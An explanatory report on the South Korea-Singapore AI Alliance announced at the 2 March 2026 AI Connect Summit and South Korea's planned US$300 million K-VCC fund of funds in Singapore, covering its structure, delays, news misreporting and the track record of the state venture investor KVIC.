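# The South Korea-Singapore AI Alliance and Its $300 Million Fund

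## What was announced on 2 March 2026, and by whom

The South Korea-Singapore AI Alliance is a planned network of AI agencies, industry associations, companies and universities from the two countries. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, presented it in a speech at the Korea-Singapore AI Connect Summit on 2 March 2026, during a state visit to Singapore. He also promised that South Korea would set up an investment fund in Singapore, worth US$300 million by 2030, and would support joint research with Singapore from 2027. Universities, companies and public agencies from both countries signed cooperation agreements the same day.

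All the money in that announcement was either South Korean or money that South Korea hoped to attract, and the fund did not yet exist. News reports were often unclear on both points. Some described a joint fund or a framework agreement signed by the two governments, but the governments' own texts support neither description.

### The two countries and their road to the summit

South Korea's importance in AI comes largely from hardware. *S. Korea to work with Singapore*, a Yonhap news agency report carried by Ten News, lists the country's strengths as semiconductors, data centres and the use of AI in manufacturing. In July 2026 the conglomerate SK Group agreed to supply $750 billion worth of high-performance chips under a long-term deal, according to The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026). Lee's stated goal is to make South Korea one of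 the world's top three AI powers.

Singapore is a financial centre, and many foreign companies run their Southeast Asian business from there. Its foreign minister, Balakrishnan (2026), told the summit in *Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* that more than 60 firms, including Google and Microsoft, had set up AI centres in the city. JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* describes S$1 billion in state funding for public AI research between 2025 and 2030, after an earlier round of more than S$500 million. Yonhap also cites AI governance and regulation as strengths of Singapore.

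Lee told the summit that the two countries could "lead in specific areas" if they filled in each other's gaps, and one area he had in mind was AI for manufacturing. Balakrishnan said their advantage lay in spreading AI widely and responsibly through society, not necessarily in building the largest language models. Neither government was proposing to catch up with the United States and China across the board. Korean startups want foreign investors and a way into Southeast Asia, and Singapore wants foreign technology companies to set up there. Balakrishnan invited Korean firms with regional plans to "take the first step in Singapore".

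The diplomacy behind the summit goes back to 2022, when, according to Balakrishnan, the two countries agreed to cooperate on AI. A Digital Partnership Agreement supplementing their 2006 free trade agreement came into force in January 2023. It deals mainly with data storage, cloud services and electronic payments, but also encourages both sides to adopt frameworks for AI governance and ethics, as the law firm Reed Smith's *Strengthening regional ties* (2026) explains. In June 2025, Lee and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, agreed by telephone to set up a "Strategic Partnership" within the year and to work more closely on AI. Lee described the call in *싱가포르의 로렌스 웡 총리와 첫 전화 통화를 나눴습니다* (2025), published by South Korea's Presidential Office.

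South Korea and Singapore announced a Strategic Partnership, a diplomatic label for a closer relationship, in Seoul on 2 November 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Official Visit by Prime Minister and Minister for Finance Lawrence Wong* (2025) prints their joint statement in full. The two governments signed one agreement on digital cooperation and another on AI safety. On AI more broadly, they promised only to "explore collaboration" in fields that included safety, industrial uses, research and embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). The statement does not include a venture fund or an AI alliance.

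Four months later, Lee made a state visit to Singapore from 1 to 3 March 2026. Choi (2026) noted in *President Lee* that it was the Lee government's first bilateral visit to a member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). On the first evening, Lee told Korean residents that the two countries could be "ideal partners" because both had made up for scarce natural resources with human capital (The Korea Times, 2026).

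Much of the later confusion about 2 March comes from treating two separate events as one. *Korea and Singapore Forge AI Partnership* (Kendall, 2026) gives their order. Lee and Wong met just after 10 a.m. and talked for 80 minutes, and officials then signed the agreements between the two governments. In the afternoon, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) hosted the AI Connect Summit, which it had organised, at the Shangri-La Hotel for about 150 entrepreneurs, investors and researchers. The fund, the research programme and the alliance were all announced at the summit.

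### The commitments

Most of the agreements signed that day were memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are written statements that the parties intend to cooperate. MOUs usually aren't legally binding, and their wording tends to be noncommittal. For example, the first item in the MOU on AI for public safety between two public agencies, HTX and South Korea's NIPA, is to explore areas of mutual interest (Chew, 2026, *HTX signs MOU with South Korea’s NIPA*).

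Lee called the fund "a global mother fund", the literal translation of a Korean term for what is usually called a fund of funds in English. A fund of funds buys stakes in venture funds, whose managers then choose which startups to invest in. For instance, if a fund of funds put $20 million into a $100 million venture fund, other investors would supply the remaining $80 million, and officials would not choose any of the companies. South Korea already uses this method at home to channel public money to startups, as the legal directory Chambers and Partners' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) describes.

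In a venture fund, a general partner generally manages the fund and decides what to buy, while limited partners put up most of the money and can lose no more than they put in. South Korea's Ministry of SMEs and Startups (the SME ministry) wants a subsidiary of its own state-backed fund manager to act as general partner. In its announcements around the summit, it named no limited partners and did not say how much of the $300 million the South Korean state would provide. The figure is therefore a target for the size of the fund, not money that anyone had set aside.

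The two ministries' plans appear in The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and Singapore Establish AI Cooperation Framework... Launch $300 Million Global Fund* and, with the clearest list of partners, in Digital Today. Together with the two governments' accounts of the leaders' meeting, they give this list of commitments that bear on AI:

| Commitment | Who made it | Money | Timing | Standing on 2 March 2026 |
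|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-VCC, an investment fund in Singapore | South Korea: President Lee and the SME ministry | Target of US$300 million (about 438 billion won) | Set-up in the second half of 2026; full size by 2030 | Pledged |
| Joint research programme in AI and digital technology | South Korea: the science ministry | 50 billion won (US$34.2 million) | Planning in 2026; five years of research from 2027 | Pledged |
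| AI Alliance | Both countries, according to South Korea's ministries | None announced | None announced | Planned |
| AI Cooperation Framework | Lee and Wong | None announced | None announced | Planned |
| MOU on AI for public safety | South Korea's National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA); Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) | None announced | None announced | Signed |
| MOU on science and technology | South Korea's science ministry; Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry | None announced | None announced | Signed |
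| MOU on intellectual property, including uses of AI | The two governments | None announced | None announced | Signed |
| MOU on AI research | KAIST Graduate School of AI; National University of Singapore School of Computing | None announced | None announced | Signed |
| Cooperation on self-driving vehicles | Autonomous A2Z of South Korea; NCS, SMRT and Tong Tar of Singapore | None announced | None announced | Signed |
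| Cooperation on AI computing, research and education | Lablup of South Korea; PTCsys and Knovel of Singapore | None announced | None announced | Signed |
| MOU on an investment partnership | Korea Development Bank; Seviora, an asset manager that belongs to Singapore's state investor Temasek | None announced | None announced | Signed |

Only two lines include a sum of money, and both are promises that South Korea made alone. The agreements that two parties signed have no published budgets. The research money, a little under $7 million a year, is much smaller than the fund. The science ministry said that projects with Singapore would have priority for this money, but did not reserve it for them.

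Reports count the agreements differently. South Korea's ministries said seven AI-related MOUs were signed at the summit. Digital Today names five agreements, which make seven only if Autonomous A2Z's three Singaporean partners are counted separately. Singapore's official list for the leaders' meeting, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *State Visit of the President of the Republic of Korea* (2026), has five MOUs and a joint statement opening talks to upgrade the free trade agreement. Several of these concern matters other than AI, such as civil nuclear energy and satellite data on pollution. The public-safety MOU between NIPA and HTX is on both the Korean and Singaporean lists, so adding the two totals would count it twice. The Korea Development Bank's agreement with Seviora isn't on either list.

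### Where news reports went wrong

The most consequential error is describing the fund as belonging to both countries. Tech Jacks Solutions' *South Korea and Singapore Target $300M Joint AI Fund by 2030* calls it joint in the headline, and New Kerala's *S. Korea, Singapore Launch $300M AI Fund to Challenge US-China Dominance* describes both countries as its founders. No official text from the day records any Singaporean money for it. Balakrishnan spoke at the summit and did not mention the fund. Wong (2026) did not mention it either in *PM Lawrence Wong at the Joint Press Conference*, though he discussed trade, nuclear energy, AI, civil service exchanges and the Korean band BTS. The Singaporean foreign ministry's account of the visit also omits it.

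The omission is weak evidence by itself, because Lee's own written summary of the visit, published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *한-싱가포르, 미래를 향해 함께 나아갑니다* (2026), also leaves out the fund, which he had announced only hours earlier. The Korean descriptions of the fund settle the question. The SME ministry called K-VCC the South Korean government's first overseas fund of funds, said that the ministry would establish it, and described no role for Singapore beyond being the fund's location and the home of some of the startups it might back.

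The SME minister, Han Sung-sook, met the chairman of Enterprise Singapore, a state agency that supports local companies. The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Han Sungsook Discusses Venture and Startup Cooperation in Singapore* reports that at the meeting Han asked Singapore to take an active part in a startup network that South Korea had set up among Asia-Pacific economies, and that she described South Korean support schemes for AI startups. It reports no contribution to the fund. During the visit, Han's ministry also presented K-VCC to venture investors from Singapore, Indonesia and Vietnam, which suggests that the search for partners was still under way. The closest link to Singaporean state-linked money was Seviora, whose agreement is with a different South Korean institution. None of this rules out a Singaporean investor later, since the fund is meant to draw in outside capital. Better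 summaries attribute the pledge to South Korea, including Reed Smith's and *Asst Prof Gun Kim on the Importance of Civil Engineering* (2026), from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU).

The word "launch" was also premature. Singapore's financial regulator did not give the fund's manager a full licence until 20 August 2026, and the SME ministry had still not created the fund at the end of that month, as Money Today's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups to Raise $300 Million Venture Fund* (2026) reported.

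In a smaller mistake that other sites copied, the Yonhap report expanded K-VCC as "Korea Venture Capital Corporation". VCC stands for variable capital company, a legal form that Singapore introduced in 2020 for investment funds, and the K stands for Korea. The mistake is understandable, because the Singapore subsidiary of Korea Venture Investment Corporation (KVIC), a state-backed body with a very similar name, is due to manage the fund. But it suggests that South Korea was founding a new state company, when K-VCC is the working name of a fund.

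On 2 March 2026, the alliance was better described as planned than launched. President Lee spoke of "the AI Alliance, which is being launched today", in the translation printed in The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung*. This is a machine translation, so the tense may not be reliable. The two ministries said the same day that the countries would "promote the establishment" of an alliance, starting with the organisations that had come to the summit. The ministries' wording is the safer guide in any case, because the science ministry has to set up the alliance, and its announcement included no membership list, budget or secretariat.

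The AI Cooperation Framework, South Korea's name for the overall arrangement, was no further along. Wong said that the two governments would "work towards a bilateral framework for specific areas of AI collaboration". Singapore's foreign ministry said, more cautiously, that the leaders had agreed to "explore developing frameworks". South Korea's presidential office said that they had agreed to "pursue" one, in a release that Diplomacy Journal published as *President Lee and PM Wong Chart New Course for Korea-Singapore Strategic Partnership*. Tech Jacks Solutions nevertheless reported that the two governments had signed the framework. The misunderstanding probably began with Lee's summit speech, in which he promised South Korean support "through the AI Cooperation Framework" as though it were already in place.

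The idea for the fund was at least a year old, though coverage of the summit tended to treat it as new. In April 2025 the SME ministry announced that KVIC had opened its Singapore subsidiary to run this same fund, under the same working name, with a target of $200 million by 2026 and a launch in the second quarter of that year. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups Establishes Local Corporation in Singapore* reported the plan. Later in 2025 the ministry published a wider venture strategy that set the target at $300 million by 2030, the figure Lee would use. By the summit, the target had grown by half, its deadline had moved back four years, and the launch had slipped to the second half of 2026.

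The fund's stated purpose also changed. In April 2025 the ministry's director of venture policy, Kim Bongdeok, described it as a way to bring foreign capital to Korean startups and help Korean venture firms set up funds abroad, with no particular emphasis on AI. At the summit it was presented as a fund for AI and "deep tech" (startups that build on new science or engineering) in both countries. In August, when the ministry announced the licence, it again spoke of investment in Korean startups generally.

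## How the $300 million fund is built and how far it has got

By early December 2026, no announcement of K-VCC's registration, first sub-fund or first investor appears to have followed its manager's licence in August.

For now, the fund is still a plan. The SME ministry has described it in short announcements since October 2024. The basic structure is the same in each, but they don't specify how much of the money is public, whether K-VCC will buy shares in startups itself, or how much has to go to AI.

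### From the ministry to a startup

KVIC, which answers to the SME ministry, owns KVIC Asia, the company it set up in Singapore in April 2025. KVIC Asia plans to create and manage a VCC, which will hold sub-funds. Korean and foreign investors will put money into the sub-funds, and that money should end up in startups.

The ministry calls KVIC Asia the general partner, although a VCC is a company and so has shareholders and a manager instead of partners. The division of labour is much the same.

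Before 2025, KVIC had only a representative office in Singapore. The office looked after its overseas funds and helped Korean startups find local investors, according to Venture Square's *한국벤처투자 “K-글로벌모펀드, 2026년까지 2억 달러 펀드 조성 목표*, which carries the ministry's announcement. To run a fund from Singapore, KVIC needed a local company that could hold a capital markets services licence. MAS generally requires firms that manage other people's investments as a business to hold this licence.

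KVIC Asia received provisional approval in July 2026 and full approval on 20 August. Money Today reported that this was the first time a foreign regulator had authorised KVIC to manage assets. The licence allows KVIC Asia to run a fund but does not provide any capital. It had to be granted before the fund could be set up, because Singaporean law requires a VCC to have a regulated manager.

### What a VCC allows

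An ordinary company is awkward to use as an investment fund because investors want to put money in and take it out as the fund buys and sells, but company law usually restricts how a company can return capital to shareholders. Singapore's law on variable capital companies (VCCs) loosens those restrictions. A VCC can issue shares when investors join, buy them back when investors leave, and pay dividends out of capital as well as profit. Its capital therefore rises and falls with the value of what it owns.

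A single VCC can also hold many sub-funds, each with its own investors and investments. The law keeps each sub-fund's assets and debts separate. Suppose K-VCC had one sub-fund with $40 million for chip startups and another with $25 million for medical AI. If the medical sub-fund failed with debts it could not pay, its creditors would have no claim on the chip sub-fund's $40 million. Investors could also choose to invest in only one of them, even though both shared a manager and a board.

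The public can't inspect a VCC's list of shareholders, though the authorities can. Choo (2025), in *KVIC, Establishes $200M K-VCC Fund in Singapore*, lists this privacy and tax incentives among the form's attractions for global investors. But because K-VCC is government-backed, the privacy also has a drawback: if a foreign company or a state investor bought into the fund, Korean taxpayers might learn of it only if KVIC, the ministry or the investor disclosed it.

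The tax benefits cover investment gains and dividends, according to The Asia Business Daily. The ministry has not said which benefits K-VCC expects to receive.

None of this requires a special arrangement between the two governments. In April 2025, 565 fund managers were running 1,029 VCCs in Singapore, and KVIC Asia is joining them through the ordinary licensing process. India published draft legislation for its own version of the VCC in June 2026. Goh (2026), in *India issues draft legislation for VCC structure*, reports that the Indian government believes the form combines the benefits of trusts, limited liability partnerships and companies while limiting their disadvantages.

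### Why South Korea wants a fund abroad

Foreign investors supplied about 2% of South Korea's venture capital when the ministry first proposed K-VCC in October 2024, according to Wowtale's *South Korea Unveils Bold Plan to Raise $12B in Venture Investments* (2024), an article on a Korean startup news site. A small group of investors, including government-backed funds, dominated the market. The ministry wanted to raise foreign investment from 200 billion won ($148 million) in 2023 to 1 trillion won ($740 million) by 2027.

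Part of the problem was paperwork. The same plan promised foreign investors a single office for reporting on their venture investments, to simplify currency transactions, and a manual on South Korea's administrative procedures. A fund in Singapore could spare them some of this work, since they would buy shares in a Singaporean company and leave the Korean paperwork to the fund's manager.

The ministry also meant K-VCC to be a platform where Korean venture firms could set up global funds cheaply, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Venture Investment Scale to Reach 16 Trillion Won by 2027*. A Korean firm that wants its own Singaporean fund has to find a licensed manager or become one, and even with a ministry's backing, KVIC Asia took about 16 months after incorporation to get a full licence. A sub-fund inside K-VCC would presumably let smaller firms skip most of that process.

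Singapore was the first location in the 2024 plan, which also raised the possibility of similar vehicles in the Middle East and in Delaware, the American state where many companies and funds register. The ministry was looking for financial centres where it could raise money, and it did not cite a partnership on AI as a reason.

Venture investment in South Korea reached $6.6 billion in the first half of 2026, up 54% from a year earlier, but weak ties with global investors were still holding startups back, according to *Deep tech rises in Korea's venture market, while global ties remain weak* (Lee, 2026). At an investment event in Seoul, Lim Jung-wook called for more global capital, more joint investment with foreign firms and more opportunities for exits, meaning sales or stock market listings that let investors cash out.

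K-VCC could help with the first two. It would help much less with exits, which depend on buyers and stock markets. A foreign fund that doubts it can sell its shares in a Korean startup has little reason to buy them, even through Singapore.

The fund is also small relative to the 2024 plan, which required foreign investment to rise by about $590 million a year. If K-VCC had raised the $200 million then planned, all from foreigners, and spent it in a single year, it would have covered about a third of that year's increase. Venture funds normally spread their investments over several years, so its contribution in any one year would be smaller. K-VCC makes more sense as a way to build relationships with foreign investors, who might later invest much larger sums directly.

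### Whose $300 million?

The ministry has published no breakdown of the $300 million, but its statements about K-VCC suggest a mix of public and outside money. In April 2025 it expected both Korean venture firms and global capital to take part, and in August 2026 it described attracting global capital as one of KVIC Asia's main tasks. The fund will probably open with less than $300 million, since the ministry speaks of expanding it to that amount by 2030.

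The public share could be low. On 13 August 2026, a week before KVIC Asia got its licence, the ministry and KVIC launched a domestic fund of about 1 trillion won (roughly $720 million) for pension funds, financial institutions and industry. The government's share was 20%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pension Funds and Financial Sector Commit 340 Billion Won*. At the same ratio, South Korea would put $60 million into K-VCC and raise the other $240 million elsewhere. The ministry has not said it will use this ratio in Singapore. KVIC Asia has no record of raising money there and may need a larger public stake to get started.

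It is also unclear how the ministry will count the $300 million. If K-VCC invests in other venture funds, the total could mean the money in K-VCC itself or the combined size of the funds it invests in. For example, if K-VCC raised $100 million and put it into venture funds that together raised another $200 million from other investors, the total would be $100 million by the first measure and $300 million by the second. Lee's promise fits the first measure better, but the ministry hasn't ruled out the second.

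How much the state could lose may also depend on the protection it gives other investors, not just on the public share. South Korea often attracts cautious investors to venture funds by taking on some of their risk. The October 2024 plan offered pension funds and other first-time investors preferential cover against losses, and put options, which are rights to sell an investment at an agreed price. In December 2025 the ministry proposed a national account through which pension funds could invest in startups, with KVIC absorbing the initial losses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fostering 50 Unicorns... Launch of the National Venture Control Tower*.

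If K-VCC made a similar offer, it could shift much of a loss from other investors to the state. Suppose a $300 million fund with $60 million of public money loses $60 million. The state would lose $12 million if all investors shared the loss in proportion, but its whole $60 million if public money took the first losses, in which case the other investors would lose nothing. The ministry has not announced any such protection for K-VCC, but foreign investors may well ask for it, given what the ministry has offered at home.

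The minister's meetings the day before the summit hint at who those investors might be. Han Sung-sook met the Singapore branch managers of major Korean banks and the head of the local office of Korea Investment Corporation, South Korea's sovereign wealth fund. She asked for channels through which financial institutions from the two countries could invest together, according to the Asia Business Daily, which mentions no commitments to K-VCC. If the early money came mainly from Korean banks and public institutions, the fund could reach a respectable size without doing much to ease the shortage of foreign capital.

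The fund's target is set in dollars, so the cost in won of any contribution from a Korean budget would vary with the exchange rate. Press reports put $300 million at about 438 billion won in March and 414 billion won in August.

### What the fund may buy

The ministry usually calls K-VCC a "mother fund", which implies that it will invest in other funds. The rest of the ministry's description is less clear. According to the April 2025 announcement, Korean venture firms and global capital would take part "as sub-funds", but investors normally put money into a sub-fund rather than become one. The Korean text has the same phrase, so the wording is not a translation error.

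The ministry may mean that each sub-fund will in practice belong to one venture firm and its backers, with KVIC Asia running the overall structure. The firm would help choose startups, and the sub-fund would buy their shares directly. This would fit the 2024 idea of a low-cost platform for Korean venture firms. Alternatively, the sub-funds could buy stakes in separate venture funds, as KVIC does in South Korea. The VCC form allows either approach, and K-VCC could use both.

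The choice affects who picks the companies and what investors pay. In a conventional fund of funds, investors usually pay both the fund's manager and the managers of the funds it invests in. KVIC Asia has not published its fees, but if, for illustration, it charged 1% a year and the venture funds charged 2%, a fully invested $300 million would cost about $9 million a year in fees. If KVIC Asia bought shares in startups itself at the same 1%, the fees would be $3 million. However, a state-owned manager would then be choosing individual startups, which the fund-of-funds model is meant to avoid.

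No minimum share for AI has been announced. Han's pledge in March covered "AI and deep tech", and deep tech is broad enough that a battery company or a rocket maker could qualify. Reports of the October 2024 plan don't mention AI in their passages on K-VCC. Korean startups are moving towards AI chips and robotics anyway, so a general fund would probably invest a fair amount in AI. But many headlines in March described all $300 million as AI money, which the ministry has not done.

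In August, the ministry did not mention the March promise to back startups from both countries. It described sub-funds through which global venture firms could easily invest in Korean startups. *싱가포르 'K-글로벌' 벤처펀드 시동...중기부, 2030년까지 3억달러 조성* (오, 2026) likewise described K-VCC as a Singapore-based fund that would invest in Korean companies.

The March and August accounts may both be accurate, since one sub-fund could back Korean startups and another Singaporean ones. The audiences also differed, as Han was speaking at a partnership event in Singapore, while the August announcement was for the Korean press. Still, the emphasis on Korean startups looks like the more reliable guide, because it appeared in 2024 and 2025, before anyone connected the fund with a state visit, and returned after the visit. Until K-VCC publishes rules on what it may buy, Singaporean founders have little more than the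 March pledge to rely on.

In the English report of that pledge, the "Korean investment" that K-VCC would attract probably means investment in South Korea, although the wording suggests Korean money going abroad. The report is partly a machine translation, and in the ministry's other statements the fund's main task is to bring in foreign money.

### Two years of preparation

The plan for K-VCC was 17 months old when Lee announced it at the summit. The ministry had published it on 2 October 2024 under an earlier minister, Oh Young-joo, and before Lee became president. Its targets have moved several times since:

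| Date | Step | Target or deadline at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | Ministry proposes K-VCC as part of a venture investment plan | $200 million by 2027 |
| April 2025 | KVIC opens its Singapore subsidiary | $200 million by 2026; launch in the second quarter of 2026 |
| 18 December 2025 | Ministry publishes a broader venture strategy | $300 million by 2030 |
| 2 March 2026 | Lee and Han pledge the fund at the AI Connect Summit | $300 million by 2030; set-up in the second half of 2026 |
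| July 2026 | MAS gives KVIC Asia provisional approval | Unchanged |
| 20 August 2026 | MAS gives full approval | Unchanged |

On 26 August 2024, a few weeks before it proposed K-VCC, the ministry announced a separate $270 million global fund in Singapore with three investment firms. Wowtale's *MSS's Major Move in Singapore* (2024) lists Pavilion Capital, Vertex and the bank OCBC among the about 80 investors at the event. So Singapore's large investors had met the ministry well before the summit, but none of them has publicly joined K-VCC.

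The ministry traces the $300 million target to the December 2025 strategy, in which K-VCC was a minor item. Wowtale's *Korea Targets 50 Unicorns, 10K AI Startups by 2030* (2025) and The Asia Business Daily's report both cover the strategy at length without mentioning the fund. The target that drew attention was 40 trillion won ($27 billion) in venture investment every year by 2030, about 90 times the full size of K-VCC. The strategy also promised campuses for Korean startups in Singapore, Tokyo, London and New York.

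The fund's location, manager, legal form and size all came from plans made before 2 March 2026. On that day, Lee and Han added the emphasis on AI, the promise to Singaporean startups and the president's personal backing.

KVIC Asia had full regulatory approval within six months of the summit, whereas many pledges from state visits never get as far as a regulator. The presidential promise may have helped keep officials' attention on the plan, but KVIC had been working towards the licence since 2025 and would probably have got it without a summit.

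When the ministry announced the licence, it said the next step was to create the VCC and its sub-funds, and that it still aimed to establish K-VCC in the second half of 2026. Noh Yong-seok, the first vice minister, said he wanted the fund to become "a core platform for venture investment in Asia".

The fund may have made progress since then without any news of it. KVIC Asia could register a VCC without a press release, and its first investors would stay unknown because the shareholder list is private. Registering a VCC is also easier than raising money for it, since a VCC can exist with almost none. Investors commit at the first close, when they sign binding agreements to supply specific amounts. K-VCC has not announced a first close or a date for one.

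## What South Korea's earlier public venture funds suggest

K-VCC has no investments to judge yet, but KVIC has been putting public money into venture funds since 2005. It has a long record in South Korea and a respectable one as a minor investor in other firms' funds abroad. KVIC Asia now has to raise its own international fund, which neither record covers. Most of the figures come from KVIC or the SME ministry, and some conflict.

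### How the fund of funds works

South Korea's venture industry grew very fast after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Mass layoffs had put skilled people on the job market, the government was promoting startups, and 91 venture capital firms opened within two years, according to slides on KVIC's history from Development Asia (2023). After the bubble burst, government policies were inconsistent, according to the slides. The government started the fund of funds in 2005 to bring startup support under one central policy, and made KVIC its general partner.

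Venture firms compete for the money in regular rounds. KVIC promises money to each winner on condition that the firm raises the rest of its fund from other investors by a deadline. When the fund sells its holdings, KVIC shares in the proceeds. The Asia Business Daily's *Focus on Nurturing AI and Deep Tech Unicorns* (2026) reports a round in which the ministry promised 875 billion won to 60 funds. The funds had three months to reach a combined 1.75 trillion won.

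Winning a round doesn't guarantee that a firm can form its fund. In 2022 some winners couldn't find enough other investors in time, even though they were raising money in their home market and already had a state investor. KVIC considered extending the deadline from September to December and letting funds start with 70% of their planned money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mother Fund Sub-Fund Managers Fail to Meet Formation Deadlines*.

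By August 2026 the fund of funds had committed 18.2 trillion won (about $13 billion) and other investors had added 32.9 trillion, or about 1.8 won for each won from the fund of funds, according to *연기금, 벤처투자로 흐른다* (김, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. Not all of the added money was private, since the article attributes it to "the private sector and others". The resulting funds had backed 12,088 companies.

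South Korea's venture capital association claims a much higher figure. In a statement opposing budget cuts, it said that each investment typically draws in over four times as much private capital, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Venture Capital Association Voices Concern*. If that figure describes who pays into KVIC-backed funds, it doesn't match the ministry's totals, but the association may be counting money that companies raised later from other funds. The association also represents an industry that receives the public money.

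The ratio has recently been lower still. In 2025 KVIC committed 2.22 trillion won to funds that raised 4.48 trillion won in all, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Venture Investment Corp. Aims to Become a Venture Investment Platform*. The public share was about half, as in the April 2026 round. At that share, South Korea would have to put about $150 million into K-VCC, compared with $60 million at a 20% share.

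### Investing through foreign firms

KVIC's experience abroad comes mainly from its Foreign VC Investment Fund programme, which the ministry and the Korean press usually call the Global Fund. It began in 2013. A foreign venture firm raises and manages its own fund, KVIC joins as one of the limited partners, and the firm promises to invest at least as much in Korean companies as KVIC commits.

K-VCC would reverse KVIC's role in the older programme, although President Lee's phrase "global mother fund" makes the two sound alike. In the older programme, the foreign firm raises money and KVIC decides whether to join. In K-VCC, KVIC Asia will manage the fund and raise money from others.

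In March, the ministry cited as evidence of its experience that it had "managed" (The Asia Business Daily's English wording) 19 funds totalling $1.8 billion in Singapore and the ASEAN region. But the funds came through the Global Fund programme, so foreign firms managed them, and the $1.8 billion would be their full size, including other investors' money.

KVIC's own contribution was probably small. *Lee Daehee, CEO of Korea Venture Investment, Emphasizes Urgent Need*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that the programme's funds had invested 1.3 trillion won in Korean companies, 2.3 times what KVIC had contributed. KVIC must therefore have put in about 570 billion won.

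The total size of the funds is less certain. The Asia Business Daily's *13 Global Fund Managers Selected* gives the ministry's figure of 12.3 trillion won for 74 funds. Later the same month, the newspaper's *Korea Venture Investment Corp. Announces 2025 Second Half Global Fund Investment Program* (2025) gave KVIC's figure of 7.43 trillion won for the same number of funds. KVIC's share was about 5% of the first total or 8% of the second. If its share in Southeast Asia was similar, between $80 million and $140 million of the $1.8 billion came from KVIC.

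The programme has grown quickly and had 84 funds by February 2026. In the first round of 2025, KVIC chose 13 managers from the United States, France, Britain, Singapore, Japan and Taiwan. It committed 170 billion won to their funds, for which the managers expected to raise 2.4 trillion won, including about 1 trillion for a single AI fund. The managers had to invest at least 270 billion won in Korean companies, which is more than KVIC's commitment but only about 11% of the expected total.

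For 2026, KVIC has about 150 billion won for the programme and offers about $10 million per fund on its general track. A manager must invest at least as much as KVIC commits in eligible Korean companies, or 1.5 times that amount if a Korean firm manages or co-manages the fund. Limited partners from outside South Korea must together put in at least as much as KVIC. The managers chosen in 2026 reportedly include Vertex, Antler and Templewater. Singapore-based Vertex had also won a place in 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Venture Investment Selects 10 Overseas VC Funds Through Global Fund*.

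### What a $10 million commitment buys

Suppose a Singaporean firm raises a $200 million fund under the 2026 terms, with $10 million from KVIC. At least $10 million must come from non-Korean limited partners, which is easy in a fund of this size. The firm must invest at least $10 million, or 5% of the fund, in Korean companies. It can invest the other $190 million anywhere. If a Korean firm co-manages the fund, the minimum rises to $15 million, or 7.5%.

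The smallest fund that could meet the rules would have $10 million from KVIC and $10 million from foreign investors, and it would have to invest half of its money in Korean companies. A $500 million fund with the same $10 million from KVIC would have to invest only 2% in them.

If fund managers invest only the required minimum in South Korea, the programme brings the country no additional capital, because the $10 million that KVIC sends abroad is matched by the $10 million the fund sends back. The country gains only if managers invest more than required or bring Korean startups useful contacts and later investors.

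Managers have in fact invested more, at 2.3 times KVIC's contribution. At that rate, a $10 million commitment from KVIC would bring $23 million to Korean companies, a net inflow of $13 million. Across the whole programme, the net inflow is roughly 730 billion won over 12 years, or about 60 billion a year. By comparison, the ministry's 2024 plan aimed to raise annual foreign venture investment by 800 billion won. Even 60 billion won a year may overstate the programme's effect, because firms that already wanted to invest in South Korea had the most reason to apply.

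The ministry has announced no minimum Korean share for K-VCC. If the ministry copied the one-times rule and put in $60 million of public money, only $60 million of the $300 million would have to reach Korean startups. A stricter rule would help Korean startups more but make the fund less attractive to foreign investors. The older programme sets no minimum for Singaporean startups, which the ministry also promised in March to support.

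### The 88% figure

Lee So-young, who has replaced Han Sung-sook as SME minister, reported the fund of funds' results to the cabinet on 8 December 2026. *국내 유니콘 88% 모태펀드 투자받아…기업가치 평균 18배↑* (홍, 2026) describes this as the results' first public release in 21 years. The report's best-known finding is that KVIC-backed funds had invested in 88% of South Korea's unicorns (43 of 49), which are startups that reached a valuation of $1 billion.

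A figure this high could easily arise even if KVIC's money made no difference, so it doesn't show that the fund of funds produced most of the country's unicorns. Unicorns raise several rounds from many investors, and KVIC has money in a large part of the Korean market. If one venture fund in three had KVIC money, and a company took investment from five funds at random, the chance that at least one of the five had KVIC money would be 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87%.

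Real startups don't choose investors at random, and the one-in-three share is only an assumption. But the example shows why the 88% figure means little unless we know what share of ordinary venture-backed companies also had money from these funds. KoreaTechDesk, a startup news site, reports that 74% of the companies newly listed in 2025 on KOSDAQ, South Korea's stock market for smaller and younger companies, were in the fund of funds' portfolio. That figure also means little without knowing how common the funds' money was among ordinary venture-backed companies.

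Timing weakens the claim further. About 27 of the 43 unicorns (63%) got the money within three years of their founding, when it is most likely to have mattered. They make up 55% of all 49 unicorns. KVIC-backed funds may have invested in the other 16 after those companies were already doing well.

The report also found that the unicorns' value had risen 18.6 times on average since the first investment. A large increase was almost guaranteed because the sample includes only companies that became extremely valuable. The 43 unicorns are about 0.4% of the companies that KVIC-backed funds have invested in, and an investor needs to know how the rest performed.

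The ministry reports that 89.5% of companies with fund-of-funds money were still in business after five years, compared with 36.4% of all startups. All startups are the wrong comparison group, because venture firms reject most of the startups they see and look for the ones likely to last, while the figure for all startups includes many that no venture investor would consider. Companies that raised similar amounts from purely private funds would be a much better comparison. The ministry also reports that jobs rose 12% after investment, but it gives no comparison group for that figure.

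KVIC could run a better test with its own records by comparing the venture firms that narrowly won funding in each round with those that narrowly lost, including the startups both groups went on to back. This would estimate the effect of its money much more accurately. The press accounts of the December report don't mention such a test.

### What research elsewhere has found

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared venture-backed companies that raised money between 2000 and 2008 in 25 countries. Companies with both private and government-sponsored venture investors raised more money than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government-sponsored investors. They were also more likely to list on a stock market or be bought, largely because they had raised more.

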